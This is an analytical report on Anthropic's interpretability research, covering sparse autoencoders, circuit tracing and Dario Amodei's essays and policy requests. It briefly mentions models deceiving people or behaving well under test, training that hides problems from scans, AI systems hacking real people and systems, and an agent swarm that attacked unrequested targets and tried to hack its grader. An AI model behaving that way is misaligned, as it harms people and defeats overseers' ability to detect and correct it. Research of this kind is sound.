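On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. He graded them in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) on the day the paper came out. The Golden Gate Claude demo did not yet exist, so the grades apply only to the paper. The predictions' wording and probabilities are preserved in a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

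| Prediction, in simplified form | Probability | In the paper? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2. Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3. A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
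| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8. Using the SAE's reconstruction errors to detect anomalies | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
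| 10. Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen because a suitable feature existed | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Total | | 3 of 10 | −0.74 |

A prediction with probability p earns the paper 1 − p points if it comes true and −p if it doesn't. The total is therefore the number of things the paper did minus the number Casper expected. The paper did three, and the probabilities add up to 3.74, so the total is 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

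This is a small shortfall. Everything Casper thought likely happened and nothing he thought unlikely did, so this was the most probable combination of results by his own estimates. If the ten outcomes were independent, those estimates imply about a one in three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things. The total also depends on how the sixth outcome is judged. Casper held that fixing a harmful behaviour should count only if the SAE did it competitively with other methods. A more lenient judge might have accepted the experiment in which Claude admitted that it could not forget a word, which would have raised the score to +0.26.

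Casper's criticism rests more on which three things the paper did than on how many. Earlier interpretability papers had already done all three, and Casper had written in advance that none of the three would show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. The question on Manifold was whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The person who settled it presumed that nobody had, answered no, and invited objections.

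### Cherry-picking, baselines and peer review

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but complained that Anthropic kept presenting cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos". The term comes from the joke about a man who drops his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Anthropic's researchers had looked for features with clear meanings and then steered those. A harder test would be whether SAEs could make changes that somebody else had chosen beforehand. In October 2024 Casper called Golden Gate Claude an impressive feat of this kind, but wished that Anthropic had tried to make a model unlearn something instead.

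This criticism is partly right. Templeton and colleagues describe one of their examples, which traces how the model works out a state capital, as "somewhat cherry-picked". But they also tested random features, and Anthropic put 1,000 random features from each dictionary online. Outsiders could use these to judge whether a typical feature made sense, but they could not use them to steer the model without Claude's weights.

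The missing baselines are a more serious problem. The paper has one comparison with a simpler method, in an appendix, using a steering direction that needs no SAE:

v = (average activations on examples with the concept) − (average activations on examples without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations should push the model towards the concept. The researchers tried this on seven concepts, usually with only one or two examples of each kind. It worked about as well as the SAE feature for two of them, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy and sycophancy, only the SAE feature worked.

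This result favors SAEs, but the researchers had picked seven cases in which feature steering already worked, so the comparison could not have revealed a case where only the simple method succeeded. They also acknowledge that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples. They see the main benefit of an SAE as supplying millions of directions from one round of training, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. They had not expected the internal-conflict feature, for instance.

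The obvious baseline for Golden Gate Claude is a written instruction to mention the bridge in every answer. Anthropic explained how steering differs from such an instruction but did not compare the results of the two. An instruction would probably have produced much of the same comedy. Steering would be more valuable where instructions fail, such as with a model that conceals what it is doing, but the demo did not test such a case.

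Casper also objected that Anthropic did not submit its interpretability work to peer review, which might have caught overstated claims and missing references. He pointed out that Anthropic had not cited a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on interpretability illusions, cases where part of a model appears to have a clear meaning but doesn't. Templeton and colleagues do list illusions among the ways their method might mislead them, though they had seen no evidence of any.

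### The charge of safety-washing

Casper wrote that he was beginning to worry that safety-washing explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He pointed to the many promotional posts by the company and its employees, and to the New York Times article, which he thought Anthropic had arranged to coincide with the paper. He acknowledged that the article discussed limitations. He also thought such publicity had helped spread false beliefs, including a claim by investors that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

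Several people defended Anthropic in the comments on *EIS XIII*. One argued that it was important to learn whether SAEs work on large models, and that independent researchers could run some of the other experiments but not that one. The next work on a comparable scale supported this, since it also came from a leading company. In June 2024, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) reported similar work by OpenAI researchers on GPT-4. The argument explains why the scaling test was worth doing, but it does not excuse the thin baselines, because Anthropic was also the only one that could run baselines on Claude 3 Sonnet.

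The same commenter thought that eye-catching results help build excitement for the field. Another thought the research was useful but would have preferred less excitement. Interpretability is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures, so it would be unfortunate if people habitually overrated it. A third complained that the paper had not tested whether turning down a sycophancy feature improved a model's scores on standard sycophancy tests, a fairly direct way to find out if the feature was useful.

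Others replied that the researchers had been open about the limits of their work. Chris Olah had told The New York Times that "lots of other challenges" remained, even though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Casper agreed that Olah and colleagues had done a good job of noting what was left to do, but he thought unqualified claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the public's misconceptions.

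Casper's evidence shows that the work was publicized before anyone had demonstrated a use for it. This doesn't establish a motive, because scientists also promote results that sincerely excite them. The paper states its limitations frankly, so it probably wasn't intended to deceive specialists. Its weak comparison with simpler methods fits branding or scientific taste somewhat better than a plan to use SAEs immediately in safety work. But researchers often test whether a method works before they test whether it is the best one available.

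### A new abstract in 2026

In May 2026 Templeton and colleagues posted the paper to arXiv, a public archive without peer review. They kept the original date of 21 May 2024 and added an abstract, which they end by acknowledging that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features "faithfully capture model computations". In the 2024 version, these points appeared much further into the paper.

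Most of the rest of the paper is unchanged. The sentence that Casper singled out is still the first of the key results, the main text makes the same comparison with simpler methods, and the references still omit the 2021 paper on illusions. The recruitment notice no longer follows the discussion of related work. The new abstract will mostly reach researchers, who could already find the limitations in the original. The people who enjoyed talking to Golden Gate Claude two years earlier are unlikely to see it.

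## Why are Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers so richly illustrated?

Steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude wrote but did not show how features combine to produce an ordinary answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that try to trace those combinations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

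Both papers appeared as long web pages with clickable diagrams. The simplest reason is that the researchers needed the diagrams, because the method can turn one short prompt into a graph with millions of connections, which nobody can read as a table of numbers. The style also comes from a journal that two of the researchers ran before Anthropic existed. It also helps the work reach people who will never check a graph.

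### Replacing the neurons

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the SAE that learns to stand in for a model's neurons. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the calculation is

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the list of activations the layer receives, and a(ℓ) gives the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets weak values to zero. ŷ(ℓ) is an estimate of the output of the layer's neurons, and the weights E and D are learned in training. As with an SAE, training penalises both inaccurate estimates and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

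Replacing the neurons with features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to read than the original but does not always behave like it. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two for a small 18-layer research model and found that their most likely next token was the same in 50% of cases. The comparison left out tokens that the original got wrong, as well as the easier ones that it predicted with high confidence. The 50% figure is for the small model only. For Haiku, the researchers report the error in reconstructing the neurons' output, which was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

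To study a particular prompt, they close this gap by adding back the missing part of each layer's output and copying the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. This guarantees that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

### From millions of connections to one diagram

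The attribution graph is a map of the corrected replacement model as it processes one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to capture. The line from a feature s to a feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the first feature and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the total input to any feature is just the sum of the lines arriving at it.

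Most of these lines hardly matter. To find the ones that do, the researchers make all the weights positive and scale them so that the lines arriving at each node add up to 1. If A is now the table of scaled weights, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct connections, A² covers routes with two steps, and so on. The researchers then delete the nodes with little influence on the output. This pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. How much to prune is a choice, however. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the default setting left 55. The graph's completeness score, which measures how far features rather than errors account for its important nodes, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

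A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines. The researchers therefore group features that play a similar role, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, and draw each group as one box. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so they do it by hand. The diagrams in the papers therefore depend on the researchers' judgements about which features belong together and which are not interesting enough to include.

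### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote "Austin". The other route runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

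A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they set the Dallas features to negative values, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that were not capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

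The last result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But the tests were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually altered whole groups of features at once, tried the change at several layers, and used the layer where it had the largest effect. Such a test can confirm that a Texas step exists and matters without confirming the rest of the graph.

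In the rhyming example, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder didn't capture the plan.

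### One prompt in four

In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases come from that quarter, and that even these cases capture only a small part of what the model does.

Examples from Ameisen and colleagues show some of the failures clearly. They gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but omits how the model recognised 1945 as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining. In another example, the model refuses a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so nobody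 can trace what prompted the refusal. This is an awkward gap for a safety tool, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange inputs.

The graphs also show only active features by default, even though the important feature may be one that the model has switched off. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them.

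More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew over later layers and were somewhat worse with larger dictionaries, so training bigger transcoders might not be enough to solve the problem.

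Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would provide only "a very modest update" against the possibility that the model was dangerous. Such candour is evidence against a purely promotional motive, though it could also help to recruit careful scientists.

### A format older than the company

In 2017 Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google, published the essay "Research Debt" in Distill, an online machine-learning journal they had helped found. They argued that a field accumulates a kind of debt when researchers publish ideas without explaining them well, because every newcomer has to repeat the effort of understanding them. They wanted clear explanation to count as research in its own right. Distill's articles used interactive diagrams that would not fit in a conventional paper.

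Olah and colleagues published their early work on circuits in image-recognition models in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Anthropic still lists this series on its interpretability site and writes that its work on language models "builds heavily" on it. The site also lists a tool for making interactive diagrams for the web. Olah and Carter are both credited on the two 2025 papers.

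This history makes it unlikely that Anthropic devised the format for its own publicity, and better supports the view that the format reflects the founders' scientific taste. But Anthropic could still keep paying for it because it also helps the brand. Anthropic's version also lacks the outside review that Distill's articles received. Distill's editors suspended the journal in 2021, partly because they were exhausted, and suggested that many such articles could be self-published in future. Anthropic's researchers publish theirs on a site that the company controls.

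### What readers can check

Lindsey and colleagues found that the raw data from attribution graphs was "not particularly useful on its own". They consider their interactive interface one of their main advances over earlier work. When the method works, a trained researcher using the interface can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two.

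They gave readers the same interface. Each simplified diagram has a link beside it to a fuller graph, where readers can select a feature, see the texts that activate it most, and follow its connections. Readers who doubt the "Texas" label can see, for example, that one of the features behind it responds to text about law and government in Texas. They can also look for an inconvenient route if they suspect the researchers left one out. A static page would have to omit most of this or put it in an appendix that would be hard to use.

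The interface takes time to learn, and Lindsey and colleagues say readers can follow the paper without it. The detailed graphs are therefore mainly for specialists, while the simplified diagrams and the plain-language post that accompanied the papers are for everyone else. If the company had wanted only publicity, it could have published just the simplified material, which would have taken less work and given critics less to examine.

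Inspecting a graph does not test the method, because Anthropic chose the prompts and exploring the Dallas graph does not show a reader how often such graphs mislead. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the selection is biased. They defend case studies by comparing their method to a microscope, whose value lies in the discoveries it makes possible. The comparison is imperfect because other biologists can put their own samples under a microscope, whereas in March 2025 outsiders could not use the method on Haiku.

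Vivid examples can also impress people more than they should. Readers can easily remember a story about a model planning to end a line with "rabbit", but they have no such story for the three prompts in four that yielded no satisfying insight. Independent reviewers could have asked for a random sample of prompts, and might also have asked how often a simpler method would have found the same mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simpler tools can test a hypothesis once somebody has thought of it, and that their graphs help people come up with hypotheses. They believe they found things they would not have guessed, but they did not register their guesses in advance or run a blind comparison.

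### Letting other people trace circuits

Anthropic reduced the problem two months later, when *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library that produces attribution graphs for popular models whose weights anyone can download. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, hosts the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had already shared the interface's code and instructions for training transcoders, but the library spared other researchers much of the work.

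The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graph, displays it in the interface used in the papers, and lets users change the strength of features to see whether the output changes accordingly. Outside researchers can choose their own prompts and publish how often the method fails. This is a disadvantage for a company that wants to protect a flattering result, and it makes selective disclosure about the method much harder to sustain.

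The library is less useful for checking claims about Claude. Finding a Texas step in an open model shows that the method can work elsewhere, and a failure to find one may be due to a weaker model or a worse transcoder. Neither result shows whether Anthropic described Haiku correctly, because checking that would require Haiku's weights. The library also needs a transcoder already trained for the model in question, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a cross-layer one can involve considerable cost and effort.

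### Emotions in April 2026

Anthropic has kept the format but now uses it for other methods. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. This resembles the simple averaging method that Templeton and colleagues used only as a comparison for SAEs.

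The researchers tested the directions more systematically than a handful of chosen prompts would allow. In one test, they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, to check that the directions tracked meaning and not particular words. In another, they had the model choose one activity from every possible pair in a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering towards "blissful" raised the average score of the steered activities by 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with what the researchers would have expected from the unsteered model.

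The company again published a plain-language version, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), and there is a short video summary. Stanford's Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory, recommended the video in its commentary *How Emotions Affect LLMs*. The laboratory was interested in the methods but thought it debatable whether a language model's computations could teach anyone about emotions in a biological brain. Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

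### A lens with code and commentators

Three months later, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h(ℓ) would alter the activations at the final layer, and average this over a thousand prompts:

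J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

The table J(ℓ) converts the activations into the form that the final layer uses. Then norm rescales them, W turns them into a score for each word or word piece, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A natural baseline is the logit lens, an older technique that leaves out J(ℓ) and treats every layer as if it were the last. Gurnee and colleagues report that the logit lens gives uninterpretable results in earlier layers where the new lens produces meaningful words.

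The experiments follow the pattern of the Dallas example. Anthropic's plain-language post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The lens also detects planned rhymes at the start of a line, which supports the 2025 finding with a different method. The paper embeds an interactive viewer that the researchers used themselves. Anthropic released code for the main methods at the same time and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration using open models.

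It also invited outside experts to respond, and published the replies of Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory behind the paper's title, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely through a shared "workspace". They discussed the work with Anthropic over several rounds before publication. In their first draft, they pointed out that the researchers had not shown information entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as it seems to in the brain, and questioned an estimate that the model's workspace held about 25 concepts at once. Anthropic's researchers ran further analyses on both points, and on the second found that the many words amounted to roughly six coherent ideas.

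Another commentator, Neel Nanda, leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, so he had no obvious commercial reason to flatter Anthropic. He included an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, and considered the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. This exchange served some of the purposes of peer review, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and unlike a journal's reviewers, they could not prevent publication. Two of them also had a stake in the theory that the paper appeared to support.

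In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) complained of "beautiful figures and a huge social media push" for a paper that he thought would probably never undergo peer review. He wrote that it was also too long for critics to address all of it promptly. He pointed out that, by the researchers' own account, the simpler logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. He also objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to replicate the work fully.

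Hoel could test one of the central claims because the code was public. The paper describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sharply divided into early, middle and late layers, with the workspace in the middle. Somebody else had used Anthropic's code to run a similar analysis on a range of open models, and Hoel saw no such sharp division in the results. He cautioned that this was an early analysis and not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had noted that the transition was more gradual in some models, and that their way of sampling layers exaggerated its sharpness.

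Hoel suspects that hinting at consciousness helps Anthropic attract talented staff and emotionally attached customers, although he accepts that such claims can also be honest. He has no direct evidence of the company's intentions. Anthropic says in its post that it has not shown that Claude feels anything or is conscious in the way people are. Still, the comparison with the brain attracted much of the attention, although the method does not depend on it. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI site Hugging Face, responded to the news that Anthropic had read Claude's thoughts with "Again?" and remarked that this time the headlines were about consciousness.

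## What do executive essays on interpretability promise, and what do they ask of governments?

In April 2025, weeks after the circuit-tracing papers appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on what companies and governments should do next. He supports his argument with two demonstrations of interpretability, Golden Gate Claude and the Dallas example from those papers, which he retells for nontechnical readers. He forecasts when interpretability will work, sets Anthropic a target for 2027, and asks governments for help. By November 2026 he was asking governments for much more, and interpretability had become a small part of his case.

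### The case for looking inside

Amodei argues that developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power, because nobody programs its behaviour directly. They can watch how the model behaves, but a deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Amodei compares relying on a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

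The same ignorance makes it hard to show that the danger is real. In April 2025 Amodei thought nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly realistic settings, partly because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" thinking about doing so. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with people who found them laughable. On this view, interpretability should appeal to people who doubt the danger as well as those who fear it.

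He expects other benefits. Developers might be able to block jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, all at once instead of discovering them one by one. Lenders might be able to use AI to assess mortgages, where the law requires an explanation for each decision. Philosophers would have better evidence about whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. Some of these benefits have little to do with preventing catastrophe, and the mortgage example is mostly a commercial argument.

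The long-run aim is a "brain scan", or "MRI for AI", that would probably detect a wide range of problems in a new model. Developers would scan the model, adjust its training and scan it again, as a doctor might before and after treatment. In a footnote, Amodei says he wants interpretability to work like a test set, the data that developers keep out of training for an unbiased check of what a model has learned. If they train a model to produce clean scans, the training may only hide its problems from the scanner. Adjusting the training after each scan has the same effect, though much more slowly. He therefore recommends being very hesitant to train production models on interpretability results, and not consulting the scanner too often during one training run.

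The argument depends on internal evidence being harder to fake than behaviour. Amodei cites one experiment as evidence that interpretability can be useful in practice. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. He does not report whether the teams that used the tools did better than the others, which would have been more informative. He acknowledges that there is still a gap "from abstract theory to practical value".

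### A forecast for the 2030s and a target for 2027

Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is more than two years before the earliest date in his forecast, even if the deadline is the end of 2027.

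Amodei's goal and forecast could fit together in two ways. He may have set his researchers a target that he expected them to miss. Or his goal of detecting most problems in the models of 2027 may be easier than diagnosing very advanced AI, the subject of his forecast. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, in which case the models of 2027 would be the very advanced ones. The goal could still be easier if "most model problems" excludes the hardest ones, such as deliberate deception, but that is the problem his safety argument is mainly about.

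The target is also difficult to measure. To say that a method detects most of a model's problems, somebody has to know how many problems there are, and nobody has a complete list for a real model. Researchers can get around this by planting the faults themselves, as the red team did, and calculating

detection rate = faults found ÷ faults planted

Suppose researchers plant 20 faults in a model. Behavioural tests, which look only at what the model does, find 14. Interpretability finds 12, ten of which the behavioural tests also found. It has detected most of the faults (60%) but added only two to what the researchers would have known anyway. Another tool might find just three faults, all of which the behavioural tests missed. That tool would fall far short of Amodei's target but be more useful for safety, because it would reveal three new faults instead of two.

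A result of 12 out of 20 also has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so it wouldn't establish that the tool finds more than half of such faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. "Reliably" ought to limit false alarms too, since a tool could catch every deceptive model by calling all models deceptive. Amodei's essay specifies none of this, so Anthropic and its critics could disagree in 2027 about whether the same results met the target.

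### Progress by December 2026

Anthropic later set itself a more modest goal with a clearer deadline, 1 October 2026. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals from the company's safety roadmap, preserves the wording from February 2026. Anthropic would systematically assess whether Claude behaved as intended, and would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in meeting the interpretability part of the goal, but high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

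This is a better goal than detecting most problems because it focuses on what interpretability adds, though it still doesn't define "meaningful". On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal, saying it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals were most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It did not report how many problems interpretability had found that behavioural tests had missed. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

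On the same day, Anthropic marked a different goal as completed and gave much more precise evidence. It had promised to build an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic compared the two on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and the system did better on 23 and no worse on the other. Anthropic can clearly grade itself in numbers when a goal allows it, and the evidence for the two goals differs partly because jailbreaks are easier to count than a model's hidden problems.

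Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) no longer lists any dated goal for alignment or interpretability. Anthropic says it tries to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, and it has promised to publish more of its thinking, so retiring the goal is not proof of failure. But it leaves outsiders without a public deadline for judging the work.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher on the interpretability team, described its change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious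 ways, including hacking real people and systems, and someone needs to find out why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The change fits the safety motive well, since Anthropic is directing researchers towards problems it has now. But an incident investigation starts from a known misdeed and looks for its cause, while the checkup Amodei described has to find problems before anyone has seen them. Anthropic now uses interpretability regularly, but it has not published evidence that the methods reliably detect most problems. It has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or more than a year if it means the end.

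### Three requests to governments

Amodei's first request in 2025 was a "light-touch" rule requiring companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from one another and show the public which companies were behaving more responsibly.

The strongest safety argument for such a rule is that it would apply to companies that would prefer to publish nothing. It would also require Anthropic to disclose if it stopped using interpretability. The strongest commercial reading is that Anthropic had already published a safety policy and a lot of interpretability research, so the rule would require little more of it and might embarrass its rivals. These readings are compatible, since Amodei wanted disclosure to reward responsible companies and presumably expected Anthropic to be one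 of them.

Disclosure also leaves a company free to decide how to describe itself. Amodei acknowledged this in September 2026, when he wrote of Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called the line a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

Second, he asked governments not to require companies to perform AI MRIs yet, because the methods were so undeveloped that nobody could say what such a law should specify. This is a sensible safety argument. A compulsory test that didn't work would give people false confidence and tempt companies to train their models to pass it, which would spoil the scan as an independent check.

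The restraint also suited Anthropic. A mandate would have applied to Claude, and the company later warned that its interpretability work might not be finished by a model's release date. Self-regulation theory would also predict that a company offers mild rules to avoid strict ones. But the restraint is evidence against the common suspicion that Anthropic promotes interpretability to burden its competitors. A company with that plan would have asked for a compulsory test that it was better prepared to pass than anyone else.

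Third, Amodei asked for well-enforced export controls on AI chips to China. He hoped these would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful AI. If China and the United States built such AI at the same time, he expected competition between them to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

The controls help interpretability only if they create a lead and companies use some of it to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries would slow down, given how much money AI can make, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe. He thought a slowdown would be barely possible if someone found truly compelling evidence of danger, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence. So the slowdown that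 interpretability might need in order to mature might not happen until interpretability has matured enough to provide the evidence.

Even without a slowdown, export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is the strongest argument for reading the request as commercial. The strongest reply is that Amodei had long supported the controls for a different reason, his belief that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI. Someone with that belief can support the controls whether or not they help interpretability, so the request is also weak evidence of why Anthropic does interpretability research.

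### Asking for more in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, addresses the risks of powerful AI as a whole. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found its remedies more worth reading than its warnings. Interpretability, which had been the subject of an essay nine months earlier, is one of several remedies in this one. An AI-generated abstract of the essay describes interpretability and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles, as vital but insufficient without government action.

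In September, Amodei went much further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

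In 2025 he thought that evidence that could justify slowing down would most likely come from interpretability. In 2026 he instead cited what AI systems had done and how quickly they were improving. People could tell that the agents had attacked the wrong targets without seeing inside them. This weakens the claim that interpretability was needed to make the danger credible, although interpretability might still help explain why the agents behaved that way.

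The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, democratic governments and companies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and the United States would seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Interpretability is not one of the five, but the introduction lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

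Interpretability became less prominent as Anthropic's requests of governments grew, whereas one might expect the opposite if the company did the work mainly to impress legislators. Embedded evaluators are also a more credible signal than a demo or an essay, because Anthropic can't choose everything they see. Both points favour taking Amodei's concern about safety seriously, but Anthropic also admits an interest in influencing officials. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes safety practices "backstopped by law" among the outcomes by which the company measures its success.

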